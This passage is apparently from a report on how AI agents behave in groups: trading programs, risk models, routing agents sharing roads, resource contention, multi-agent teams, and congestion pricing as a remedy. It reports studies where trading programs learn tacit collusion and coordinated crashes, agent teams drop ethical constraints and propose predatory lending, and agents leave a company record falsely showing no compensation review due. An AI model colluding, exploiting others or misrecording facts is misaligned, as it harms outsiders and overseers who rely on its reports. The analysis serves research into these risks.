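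The broader claim in Brown's title is harder to accept. Dou and colleagues compare the programs with competitors who already hold back somewhat, as traders with private information always do, because buying too much would reveal what they know. In the invented example, each trader would buy 4,000 shares when competing but only 3,000 in a cartel. That extra caution makes the investors on the other side lose more and the price less accurate, whether or not anyone calls it collusion.

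The lack of an agreement makes the problem harder for regulators to deal with. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has warned that trading programs could learn to coordinate on their own. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, argues that analysing each program in isolation is not enough, since each one learns from an environment made up largely of other programs.

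Newer simulations suggest that more capable programs could also make markets less stable. In slides for the same forum, Goldstein (2026) describes trading programs that can plan ahead. They learn to buy together until they create a bubble and then to sell together, causing something like a crash. According to Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the programs do this when many other investors chase price trends, and those investors bear the losses. Again, the programs do not communicate with each other.

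### When prudent firms sell at the same time

Firms can cause a crash without trying to profit from one. A risk model is software that estimates how much a firm could lose and limits what the firm may hold. If many firms use similar models, a fall in prices leads them all to sell at once, which pushes prices down further.

Suppose ten funds each own $100 million of the same shares, bought with $20 million of their own money and $80 million of loans. Each fund's risk model limits its holdings to five times its own money. This limit is sensible for a single fund, since without it a 20% fall in price would wipe out the fund's own $20 million.

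Now the shares fall by 1%. Each fund loses $1 million and has $19 million of its own left, so it may hold only $95 million of shares. It has $99 million, so it sells $4 million. If every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, the effect depends on how many funds follow the same rule:

- A single fund's sale lowers the price by another 0.04%, which hardly matters.
- Ten funds sell $40 million between them, which lowers the price by another 0.4%. That triggers further sales about 40% as large as the first round, and so on. The total fall comes to about 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67%.
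- With 20 funds, the same calculation gives a total fall of 5%.
- With 25 funds, each round of sales causes another just as large, and the fall stops only when someone outside the group buys.

The calculation is approximate because the funds' holdings shrink as they sell, but it shows that the number of firms using the same rule can matter more than how cautious each firm is.

In this example, each fund does what is best for its own safety and for the banks that lent it money. But when one of the ten sells $4 million of shares, the price drops 0.04%. This reduces the value of the group's holdings by $0.4 million, and the other nine funds bear $0.36 million of that loss. Investors with cash gain because they can buy the shares cheaply. Much of the damage is therefore a transfer from the funds to these investors, as with a high battery price, unless the drop bankrupts funds or forces banks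 to stop lending to sound businesses.

Like a replay of recorded traffic, a test of one fund's risk model on past prices would miss almost all of this. A more accurate model would not solve the problem either. A fund whose model predicted the other funds' sales would sell before them, which would start the fall sooner.

A spreadsheet with the same rule would sell just as fast, so none of this requires AI. AI would make the problem worse if it led firms that now judge risk differently to rely on the same few models. Dou and colleagues note that trading systems often build on similar underlying models, though their concern is collusion. If five of the ten funds followed a different rule and did not sell, a 1% fall would grow to only 1.25%. A supervisor who checked each fund's model separately would approve all ten in either case. The supervisor would have to compare the models to tell the two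 cases apart.

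## AI agents that share a road or another limited resource

The ten funds in the last example all sell at once because they follow the same rule. Something similar can happen when many people let copies of the same language model decide for them, since copies given similar information tend to choose alike. That does no harm when the users want a film recommendation, but on a road, at a charging station or on a shared server, each user does better if the others choose something else.

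### Fifty agents and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 AI agents commute on two identical roads. Each agent was a separate copy of the language model GPT-5.4-mini. Every morning it chose a road without seeing the others' choices, knowing only its own roads and travel times from the last five days and, in most versions, a traffic message. A road that carries n of the N commuters takes

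20 + 80n/N minutes

If a share p of the commuters takes one road, the average trip takes

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes

The lowest possible average travel time is therefore 60 minutes, with 25 agents on each road. That is also the only split at which no agent can save time by switching. Unlike in Braess's paradox, each agent's interests do not conflict with the group's.

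The researchers tried four kinds of daily message and ran each version ten times for 60 days.

| Daily message | Share taking the road that was emptier the day before | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers would see it and switch | 4% | 95 minutes |

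Agents that tossed a coin every morning would have averaged 60.8 minutes, so all four versions did worse than chance.

Without a message, the agents switched roads together. In one run, all 29 agents on the slower road left it the next day, while most of the others stayed. That put 48 agents on one road and two on the other, and the crowd then kept switching between the roads. The bare tip worked fairly well because only about half of the agents followed it.

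With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the same crowded road day after day. In one run, 89% of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Each agent probably avoids the empty road because it expects others to rush there, and because they all avoid it, the road stays empty. All ten groups were still stuck in this pattern after forty more days of bad commutes.

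### An error that all the agents share

Suppose 47 agents are on one road, where the trip takes 95.2 minutes, and three are on the other. An agent that switched to the less crowded road would finish in 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. It would also shorten the trips of the 46 agents remaining on the crowded road by 1.6 minutes each, and lengthen those of the three agents it joined by the same amount.

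The jam is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, nor a case of good individual decisions adding up to a bad result, since nearly every agent chose badly. Scoring each decision against the actual traffic would have revealed the fault at once. A test that showed the warning to a single agent and asked whether its answer was sensible could easily have missed it, because avoiding a road that everyone else is about to take is sensible. The forecast was wrong only because the other drivers reasoned the same way.

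When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times after 30 days, congestion did not ease right away. The next morning, 96–100% of the agents took the empty road, and the jam moved there. Over the following weeks, the average trip settled at 67 to 74 minutes, about the usual level for that message.

Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, the researchers gave the warning to some and yesterday's travel times to the rest. With 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 warned agents, the average trip took 71, 65, 69, 80 and 95 minutes. Agents that see the travel times take the emptier road too often, about 70% of the time, and warned agents almost never take it. If 30% of the agents get the warning, the share on the previously emptier road should be about

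0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4% ≈ 50%

This predicts roughly where the best mix lies, but its travel time estimate of about 60 minutes for five warned agents is too low because the split still varied from day to day.

### When people share the roads with agents

In the same study, 240 paid participants played the game in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for short trips. Six groups saw the travel times and six saw the tip with the warning. The average trip took 62 minutes with either message, the same as coin tosses would give in a group of that size. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

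People did better because their habits differed, not because they all found the right answer. Some nearly always followed the tip and others nearly always avoided it, so the group split almost evenly. The agents' habits were almost identical. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because only their instructions said to consider how others might react.

In another 24 groups, people and agents shared the roads, and everyone got the tip with the warning.

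| AI agents among 20 commuters | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Everyone's average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 minutes | – | 62 minutes |
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 20 | – | 96 minutes | 96 minutes |

For the row with 15 agents, the formula gives 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people if all the agents take one road and the five people take the other. The people learned to use the road that the agents avoided, and in the last ten days they took it 95% of the time. They did this without knowing how many agents there were. Their guesses of the agents' share of the group averaged between 63% and 69%, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

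The five people benefited from the agents' mistake and reduced the overall delay it caused, since the average trip was much shorter than in a group made up entirely of agents. But anyone who had delegated the choice would have spent almost twice as long on the road as someone who had not. Each agent could still have cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44 by joining the five people.

A company that piloted such an agent with a quarter of the commuters would not have seen the harm, because agents and people did equally well at that share. The harm appeared only as more commuters used the same model. The trend held in all eight sets of groups, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it appears, because some sets shared recruiting sessions and the groups that needed the most people filled up first.

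Agents can also bear unequal burdens. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time. They found that two agents could end up speeding each other through the queue while the others waited.

### Why similar choices make demand swing

Suppose each of N agents asks for a resource with probability q. The average number of requests is Nq whether or not the agents choose alike, but the variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is not the same:

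- If they choose independently, the variance is Nq(1 − q).
- If they all choose together, it is N²q(1 − q), which is N times as large.
- If they form blocs that each act as one, it is q(1 − q) times the sum of the squared bloc sizes.

If ten agents share a server with room for seven, and each requests it half the time, average demand is five whether or not the agents act together. They overload the server 5.5% of the time if they choose independently, 25% if they form two independent blocs of five whose members all make the same choice, and 50% if all ten make the same choice.

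Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, measured this with newer models. Four agents each decided once whether to take part, and the aim was for a third of them to take part. The loss was the squared gap between the actual share and a third. By the formulas above, if each agent takes part with probability one third, the average loss should be 0.056 when the agents choose independently and four times as much, 0.222, when they all make the same choice.

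When each agent's prompt contained its own random ID code, groups of GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost between 0.041 and 0.051, slightly less than independent agents would. When all four agents saw the same code, they made the same choice in 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups, and the loss rose to 0.21 and 0.19 respectively. The models behaved as if they read the code as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range, so agents with the same code tended to make the same choice.

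Each agent still took part about a third of the time on average, so a test of individual agents would have found nothing wrong. Codes that begin with the time of their creation caused a different failure. These codes differed between agents but all fell in the lowest third, so more than 90% of the agents took part.

Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently helped only partly, since 61% and 69% of the groups with a shared code were still unanimous. Giving each agent a private random number worked. In all 768 answers, the three models tested this way took part when their number was below a third and stayed out otherwise.

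Language models also often give the same answer when they are rewarded for giving different ones. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs to name, for example, a city, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. Pairs of different models agreed less often, which suggests that using a variety of models would help. But using models from different companies may not be enough. Given the same ID codes, GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini models made the same choice 91–95% of the time, whereas independent agents would have agreed about 53% of the time.

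### The ratio of capacity to agents

Johnson's experiment with seven small language models varied the resource's capacity from one agent to six. Each model read how many agents had asked for the resource in each recent round and predicted the number for the next round. Separate software turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. A number called the agent's disposition then determined how far the agent followed that forecast or did the opposite.

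Johnson compared five populations of agents, from simple coin tossers to a mixture of models that learned from their results and sorted themselves into groups. More sophisticated agents made outcomes worse when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and better when it was above that. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two chargers to run cheap, identical software, but to pay for diverse models that learn if it has five chargers.

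Johnson attributes the crossover to the size of the groups. The seven agents usually split into groups of three, three and one, so the squares of the group sizes add up to 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 if all seven moved together. When capacity was scarce, letting the agents form groups reduced overload by about 12 percentage points.

There is a simpler explanation for most of the pattern. The coin tossers' coin was weighted to match the capacity, so with two places for seven agents, each asked two-sevenths of the time. The dispositions of the learning agents in the mixed populations began evenly spread between following the forecast and opposing it. If they all have the same forecast, about half of them ask, whatever the forecast or the capacity. One can work out how often the system would overload if the agents did nothing cleverer than that:

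| Places for seven agents | Each agent asks half the time | Each agent's chance matches the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 26% |
| 2 | 77% | 32% |
| 3 | 50% | 35% |
| 4 | 23% | 36% |
| 5 | 6% | 36% |
| 6 | 1% | 34% |

The columns cross between three and four places, as Johnson's populations did. With one place, Johnson's most sophisticated population overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% in the table. The table doesn't reproduce the experiment, because the real agents learned as they went and their forecasts differed. But it does suggest that the failures at scarce capacity came largely from demand that ignored the capacity, and less from sophistication itself. Simple software would do well with two chargers only if someone set it for that number.

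Johnson also reports that some agents benefited from the chaos, winning up to 84% of rounds when there was only one place. But an agent could also win a round by holding back while the system was overloaded. Since so few rounds were free of overload, most of those wins must have come from holding back.

Another reason for caution is that the models were tiny by current standards, with between 124 and 410 million parameters, and Johnson wrote the group-forming mechanism by hand. Johnson argues that small models are realistic for devices that have to work offline. It is unknown whether such devices would form groups without being programmed to.

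### Larger models that know the capacity

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a companion experiment with larger models, which were told both the capacity and the number of agents. Four agents competed for two places. Large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. If four agents decided by coin toss, they would overload it 31.25% of the time.

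Tossing a coin is a good benchmark for safety, but the scoring gave each agent a reason to go more often than that. Agents earned a point for going when there was room or for staying home when there was an overload, and lost a point otherwise. If the other three toss coins, going wins if at most one of them goes, which happens half the time. Staying home wins only if all three go, which happens one time in eight. In the Nash equilibrium where all four go with the same probability, that probability is about 65%, and the system overloads 57% of the time.

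By this calculation, the smaller models did roughly as well as selfish agents that reason perfectly. Most of the gap between them and the coin could come from the rules of the game, which makes it unlike the jam on the two roads. The large models overloaded the system more than this equilibrium predicts, plausibly because they reasoned alike. But Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the personalities the researchers assigned and in how they added randomness. Personality alone had a large effect. With three agents and one place, large models that the researchers described as optimists caused an overload in 89% of rounds, and cautious ones in 25%.

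Groups of three or four are also very small. Lee, Bu and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that systems of two or three agents are too small for social phenomena to appear. Blocs can form in a group of four, but we can't infer from that how many would form among a thousand agents.

### Do newer models do better?

Ezaki and colleagues also tested the two tip messages in the two-road game on other models, and on reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The figures are averages over five runs.

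| Model | Tip only | Tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 67 minutes | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62 minutes | 75 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 minutes | 78 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 minutes | 88 minutes |
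| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 minutes | 83 minutes |

Reasoning largely prevented the jam in the older GPT model but caused it in the newer GPT-6 Luna, even when agents received the tip without the warning. In that condition, Luna's stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding in 88% of decisions, compared with 61% for the older model, so Luna had apparently inferred the warning on its own. Claude and Gemini barely reacted to the warning, mainly because they already avoided the recommended road about three-quarters of the time. Adding the warning therefore had a large effect only in certain models, but agents choosing alike caused long trips in several.

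The shared-ID experiment supports the same conclusion. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol ignored the codes, and with reasoning it found a rule in them for deciding when to act. The rule is a clever way for a single agent to act a third of the time, but it causes the problem when four agents have the same code, because it leads them all to make the same choice.

Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, used a language model to simulate 40 commuters. All of them took the same route on the first day, but after six days 15 were taking one route and 25 the other. Both routes then took 65 minutes, so nobody had a reason to switch. Agents can evidently learn to spread out from experience alone in some setups, though the GPT agents without a message never did in 60 days.

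What the agents see may explain part of the difference. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, found that agents in a routing game came closest to equilibrium when they saw a summary of past rounds instead of the full record, were told how much time the best route would have saved them, and saw little about the others' choices. (Their game included a network with Braess's paradox, where reaching equilibrium leaves drivers worse off.) Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, found a compatible result with ten copies of a small model. Showing agents more of one another's past choices tended to lower the group's score in a game about avoiding a crowded venue, but not in games where the group does best by agreeing.

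With some resources, overuse today also leaves less for tomorrow. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) let four copies of a model draw on a shared energy reserve that refills fastest when it is neither full nor nearly empty. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. All three kept the reserve healthy when the group's total demand was no more than the fastest refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, and within five to seven rounds the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest.

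The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The agents behaved as if they cared much less about later rounds, although their instructions were to keep their own electricity supply going. The outcome resembles the familiar story in which each user gains by taking more and everyone loses, but these agents would have done better for themselves by choosing differently, as on the two roads.

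## Would a better-aligned agent avoid the problem?

The agents on the two roads chose badly even for themselves, so it is natural to hope that better agents would fix the problem. An optimist can extend that hope to most of the earlier cases:

1. A fully aligned agent cares about everyone its decisions affect, not just its user.
2. It can foresee what happens when many agents act as it does.
3. Acting on that foresight improves the system outcome.

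If all three premises hold, a system that gets worse shows that its agents were poorly aligned, and no limit of alignment is involved.

Some failures do fit this account. Phantom restaurant bookings are dishonest, so an agent with ordinary scruples would not make them. But if "fully aligned" just means "brings about the best result for everyone", misalignment becomes the untestable catch-all that Großmann criticises. The argument is interesting only if developers can build alignment into an agent and check for it before release.

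### Whose interests an aligned agent serves

Developers do not currently aim for agents that weigh everybody equally. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, "but without representing their interests". It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others.

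An agent built this way would refuse to add an invented diagnosis to a hospital's bill. It could still look for every diagnosis the record supports, and the insurer's agent could dispute each one. Both agents would be behaving well, but the hospital and insurer would still pay for the disputes. The contractor comparison also assumes that a safety code already exists, and no such code limits how many drivers an app may send down one street.

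Developers could try to avoid the problem by building impartial agents. But people choose their agents, and few hospitals would pay for one that gave as much weight to the insurer's money as to theirs. Partiality is also useful in some settings. A market works better for customers when each shop's software competes for their business, and a defendant needs a lawyer who is on their side.

### How far an agent can see

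Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why an agent cannot simply predict how others will respond to it. A capable new system creates situations with no precedent in the data. People who know that a system is predicting their behaviour may change it. And the number of possible combinations of responses grows too fast to work through.

These are good reasons to doubt that an agent can have perfect foresight, but it often doesn't need it. A routing agent can work out how much a car delays others using only the number of cars on the road and how quickly the road slows as more arrive. Predicting what the other drivers will do next is harder. The warned agents on the two roads tried this, and they jammed one road because they all made the same wrong forecast.

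More capable models may still make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared over 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

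More reasoning doesn't reliably make agents cooperate either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where the group does best if everyone contributes but each player gains by leaving it to the others. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so had no downside for them. These results count against the idea that cooperation will arise as a by-product of intelligence, but an optimist about alignment can fairly answer that these models were badly aligned.

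### Policies that undermine themselves

Trivedi and colleagues, who call training against an unresponsive world "solipsistic", also argue that an agent can defeat its own purpose by getting better at it. Write J_train for an agent's performance on historical data and J_deploy for its performance after others have responded. A policy, meaning the agent's way of choosing actions, is self-undermining when

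∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

Each ∇ is the direction of change in the agent's settings that raises that measure fastest. If the product is negative, a small step in the direction that raises the test score fastest makes real performance worse.

Suppose a shopping agent delays buying concert tickets to get a late discount. At last year's prices, waiting k days would have saved its user 10k dollars. But when agents wait, venues cut their late discounts, which reduces the saving by 2k² dollars.

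| Days the agent waits | Saving on last year's prices | Saving after venues respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $20 | $12 |
| 3 | $30 | $12 |
| 4 | $40 | $8 |

The test overstates the saving in every row, but waiting longer lowers the real saving only beyond two and a half days. Past that point, longer waits still raise the test score.

The paper proves that this happens when others respond strongly enough and their responses hurt the agent's own performance. It assumes these conditions and does not measure how often they hold. The definition of self-undermining also covers only harm to the agent's own goal. For example, a hospital's coding tool that keeps paying for itself while costing the insurer more is not self-undermining, even though the overall system is worse off. When a policy does undermine itself, even a developer who cares only about the user has a reason to drop it,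 if tests reveal the problem.

### When holding back helps, and when it does harm

Suppose an agent cares about others and knows how much it delays them. In the 4,000-driver example, when everyone takes the shortcut, one driver who goes back to an old route needs 85 minutes instead of 80. This removes a car from one narrow road, saving the 3,999 other drivers 0.6 seconds each, or about 40 minutes in total. The others save eight times as much time as the driver loses, but only that driver would notice the difference.

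As more drivers use altruistic agents, which count the delay they cause others as if it were their own, the results follow the earlier table for the app in reverse, with these agents' users on the old routes. The average travel time keeps falling until seven-eighths of drivers use altruistic agents, where it reaches its minimum. Once more than a quarter of drivers use them, even those drivers' trips take less than the original 80 minutes. But at every level of adoption, a driver with an altruistic agent could save time by switching to a selfish one, and the saving grows from 5 minutes to 22.5 as adoption rises. An alignment method that depends on users accepting this disadvantage will therefore lose users just as it starts to work.

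Altruism can also make traffic worse when only some drivers are altruistic. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proves that total travel time is as low as possible if every driver is altruistic. If only some are, total travel time can be up to 1.5 times what it would be if none were, even when delays rise linearly with traffic. The possible harm is greatest when exactly half the drivers are altruistic.

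In an invented example, crossing a bridge takes each driver 3 minutes for every 100 cars on it. The 1,000 drivers from an eastern town can take the bridge or a 59-minute detour. The 1,000 drivers from a western town can take the bridge or their own road, which always takes 30 minutes. At first the eastern drivers use the bridge, the western drivers use their own road, and every trip takes 30 minutes.

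Then the eastern drivers get altruistic agents. A car on the bridge takes 30 minutes to cross and adds a total of 30 minutes to the other drivers' trips. Together that makes 60 minutes, so the agent picks the 59-minute detour. But as soon as one eastern car leaves, the bridge is slightly quicker than the western road, and a western driver takes the free place. This continues until all 1,000 eastern drivers are on the detour and western drivers have filled the bridge. The average trip now takes 44.5 minutes, and no driver has a shorter trip than before.

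The eastern agents counted the externality, but they mistakenly held everyone else's behaviour fixed, as a per-decision evaluation does. An agent that foresaw the western drivers' response would have stayed on the bridge. Brown's theorem therefore shows that agents who care about their effects on others can still do harm if they don't foresee how others will respond. It doesn't refute the optimist, who assumed both care and foresight. The title is also too sweeping, because the theorem concerns worst cases.

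*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) identifies two conditions under which having more altruists never raises total travel time. All drivers must be able to use every route, and no part of the network may be laid out like Braess's. The bridge example breaks the first condition, since eastern drivers can't use the western road. The 4,000-driver example shows that these conditions aren't necessary.

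Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2018), in *Altruistic Autonomy*, are more hopeful about roads that self-driving cars share with human drivers. They prove that in some networks even slight altruism reduces total delay by an arbitrarily large factor. In their traffic simulations, average delay fell to a quarter of its level in the worst pattern that selfish drivers could settle into. Selfish drivers can also settle into much better patterns, so altruism may account for only part of that reduction.

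### Following a rule, or letting the provider coordinate

An optimist has two good replies. One is that an agent need not predict the others if it follows the rule it would want all of them to follow. Anthropic's document contains a version of this idea. It describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices" because many people send Claude similar messages, and it suggests imagining 1,000 users sending the same one. The passage is about requests whose answers a few users might misuse, but the same reasoning applies to congestion.

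On the two identical roads, the rule would be to toss a coin, which would have worked better for the agents than their reasoning did. In the 4,000-driver example, it would be to take the shortcut one day in eight. The rule even helps the eastern drivers. If everyone in both towns considered the delay they cause others, about 983 eastern cars would use the bridge. If the eastern agents keep to that number while the western drivers consider only their own travel time, the average trip still takes about 30 minutes.

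The rule works less well in a contest. In the game between the hospital and the insurer, the best rule for both is to buy no tool. If the hospital follows it but the insurer buys a tool, the hospital loses 3, instead of the 1 it would lose by buying one too. The combined loss shrinks from 2 to 1, but the insurer, which broke the rule, gets all the benefit.

The other reply is that a company whose model makes millions of decisions can coordinate them centrally instead of relying on each copy's judgement, as Google did when it rerouted a few drivers in ten cities. Such a company may not need to be altruistic. Suppose one app serves 2,000 of the 4,000 drivers, and a rival sends all its own users over the shortcut. If the first app does the same, everyone needs 80 minutes. If it sends only 500 of its users over the shortcut, their average trip falls to 74.4 minutes, the lowest it can achieve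 for them, because the users it keeps off the shortcut slow the others less.

The rival's users gain far more, since their trips fall to 65 minutes, so anyone comparing the two apps would choose the rival's. A provider can therefore coordinate most easily when it has little competition, or when it asks so little of each user that nobody minds. Coordination can also serve a bad goal. If one company sets prices for both battery shops, it can coordinate them perfectly by charging $20 at both.

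### What happens in teams of well-behaved models

Shen and colleagues tested a related assumption, that a group of aligned agents is itself aligned. They based ten consultancy tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies, so the profitable answer was one a regulator had treated as unlawful. The other two tasks involved software, one for recommending news articles and one for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers gave each task to a single agent and to a team of agents, all running Claude Opus 4.1. Another language model graded the consultancy proposals for business value and for ethics, using criteria adapted from Claude's constitution. For the software tasks, the researchers measured results directly, such as the share of sepsis cases missed.

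In one task, a bank wanted higher profits from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, the team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

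The ethical goal got lost when a manager agent split the work, because rules the manager had not written into a subtask tended to disappear. Some agents objected by email, but others ignored them and then left them off later messages. In the news task, one agent had built a fairly balanced ranking method but approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

Single agents refuse more often than teams, but refusals account for only about 22% of the gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals also scored the teams lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

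The most relevant result for the optimist comes from repeating the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5:

| Task | Team's ethics score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | The same, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

In two settings the newer model almost closed the gap. In the news task the gap stayed the same, but the single-agent and team scores both rose by 0.213, so a team of the newer model did better than a single agent of the older one. These results support the view that better models make better groups, though Opus 4.5 may differ from its predecessor in more than alignment. Not every model shows the gap, since GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team.

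The study provides little evidence about the other failures in this report, because all the agents in a team worked for the same client towards the same goal. There were no rival users, and nobody outside the team responded to what it did. The study does show that we cannot safely infer how a team will behave from tests of a single member, even when interests do not conflict.

A smaller experiment, *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, supports the same conclusion. Five agents with different jobs handled a customer's outage at a simulated company. Each described the cause in terms that suited its own role, and the company's records ended up wrongly showing that no compensation review was due. All five agents received clear evidence late in the exercise, but none corrected the record. A single agent given the same scenario got it right. However, several earlier scenarios had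 produced no such failure, so the experiment shows only that the failure can occur.

### A charge for the delay a driver causes

Governments can also leave the agents as they are and change what it costs to use the road. Suppose x cars use a road and each takes ℓ(x) minutes. Together they spend xℓ(x) minutes, and one more car raises this total by

ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x)

where ℓ′(x) is the extra time that one more car adds to each trip. The new driver spends the ℓ(x) minutes personally, and the other drivers bear the xℓ′(x). A congestion charge equal to xℓ′(x), converted into money, makes the driver pay for that delay. It is the same amount that an altruistic agent adds when it weighs up a route, so the charge leads self-interested drivers to choose as altruists would.

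In the 4,000-driver example, the average trip is shortest when 500 people take the shortcut. Each narrow road then carries 2,250 cars and takes 22.5 minutes to drive. The right charge for using a narrow road is also worth 22.5 minutes, or $15 at $40 an hour. The wide roads have no charge because extra cars don't slow them.

| Route | Driving time | Charge, in minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (two narrow roads) | 45 | 45 | 90 |
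| Either old route (one narrow road) | 67.5 | 22.5 | 90 |

The two choices are equally good once time and money are both counted, so nobody gains by switching. An app that looks for the best trip for its own user by that measure will now help produce the best result for everyone. It doesn't need to consider other drivers' interests or predict what they will do.

However, whether drivers benefit from the charge depends on how the city uses the revenue. Before the charge, a trip took 80 minutes. Now the travel time and the charge together are equivalent to 90 minutes, so drivers are worse off until the city spends the money. The revenue averages about $16.90 per driver, or 25.3 minutes. If the city returns it equally to everyone, the total falls to the equivalent of 64.7 minutes and all drivers gain.

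The calculation assumes that everybody puts the same value on time. Brown points out that if some drivers ignore the charge, it can do the same harm as partial altruism, for the same reason.

### New York's congestion charge

In the 1950s, the economist William Vickrey proposed charging drivers in Manhattan. Plans failed in 1977, 1987 and 2008, and the charge began in January 2025. Most cars pay $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) measured the charge's effects with Google Maps data, comparing New York with a weighted mix of other large US cities whose traffic had changed in a similar way before the charge.

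Speeds in the charging zone rose by 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and about 10% afterwards, which suggests that some drivers came back when they found the roads clearer. This induced demand didn't cancel the gain, because anyone who returns still has to pay the charge. Traffic can still look unchanged to residents. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* lists factors that tend to slow traffic, including cheaper petrol and more delivery vehicles, so a simple before-and-after comparison would probably understate the charge's effect.

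Before the launch, 90% of economists in a survey expected much less congestion in the zone, but most were unsure whether traffic just outside it would get worse. This suggests that even experts can foresee only part of a response. Speeds outside the zone also rose, because cars heading for the zone use those roads too. Trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4% to 1.9% faster.

Those small gains matter most in total. Slides for an earlier draft, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues' *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, give daily figures for private cars, valuing time at $40 an hour:

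| | Trips into the zone (charged) | All other trips (free) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Net effect on drivers | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

As in the 4,000-driver example, the people who pay lose on average before the city spends the revenue. The figures cover only trips still made, so they leave out the loss to people who stopped driving into the zone.

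Other results are mixed. *Congestion Pricing and Emergency Medical Service Response* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) found that ambulance travel times fell by 63–70 seconds, or about 5–6%. But Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality, as did New York's health department (Warren, 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*). The department also found none of the increase in pollution that opponents had predicted near highways outside the zone.

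The charge is a crude version of the formula. It covers one area and costs the same at 6 a.m. as at 5 p.m., although a car causes far more delay when roads are crowded. Its success is therefore good evidence that changing incentives works even when the price is only roughly right.

### Which remedy suits which problem

| Remedy | What it requires | What happens if only some take part |
|---|---|---|
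| Agents that weigh effects on others | Knowledge of the delay or loss they cause, and of how others will respond | Their users pay for other people's gains, and the total can get worse |
| A platform that coordinates its agents | A large share of the decisions, and a goal that includes outsiders | Users of rival platforms gain most |
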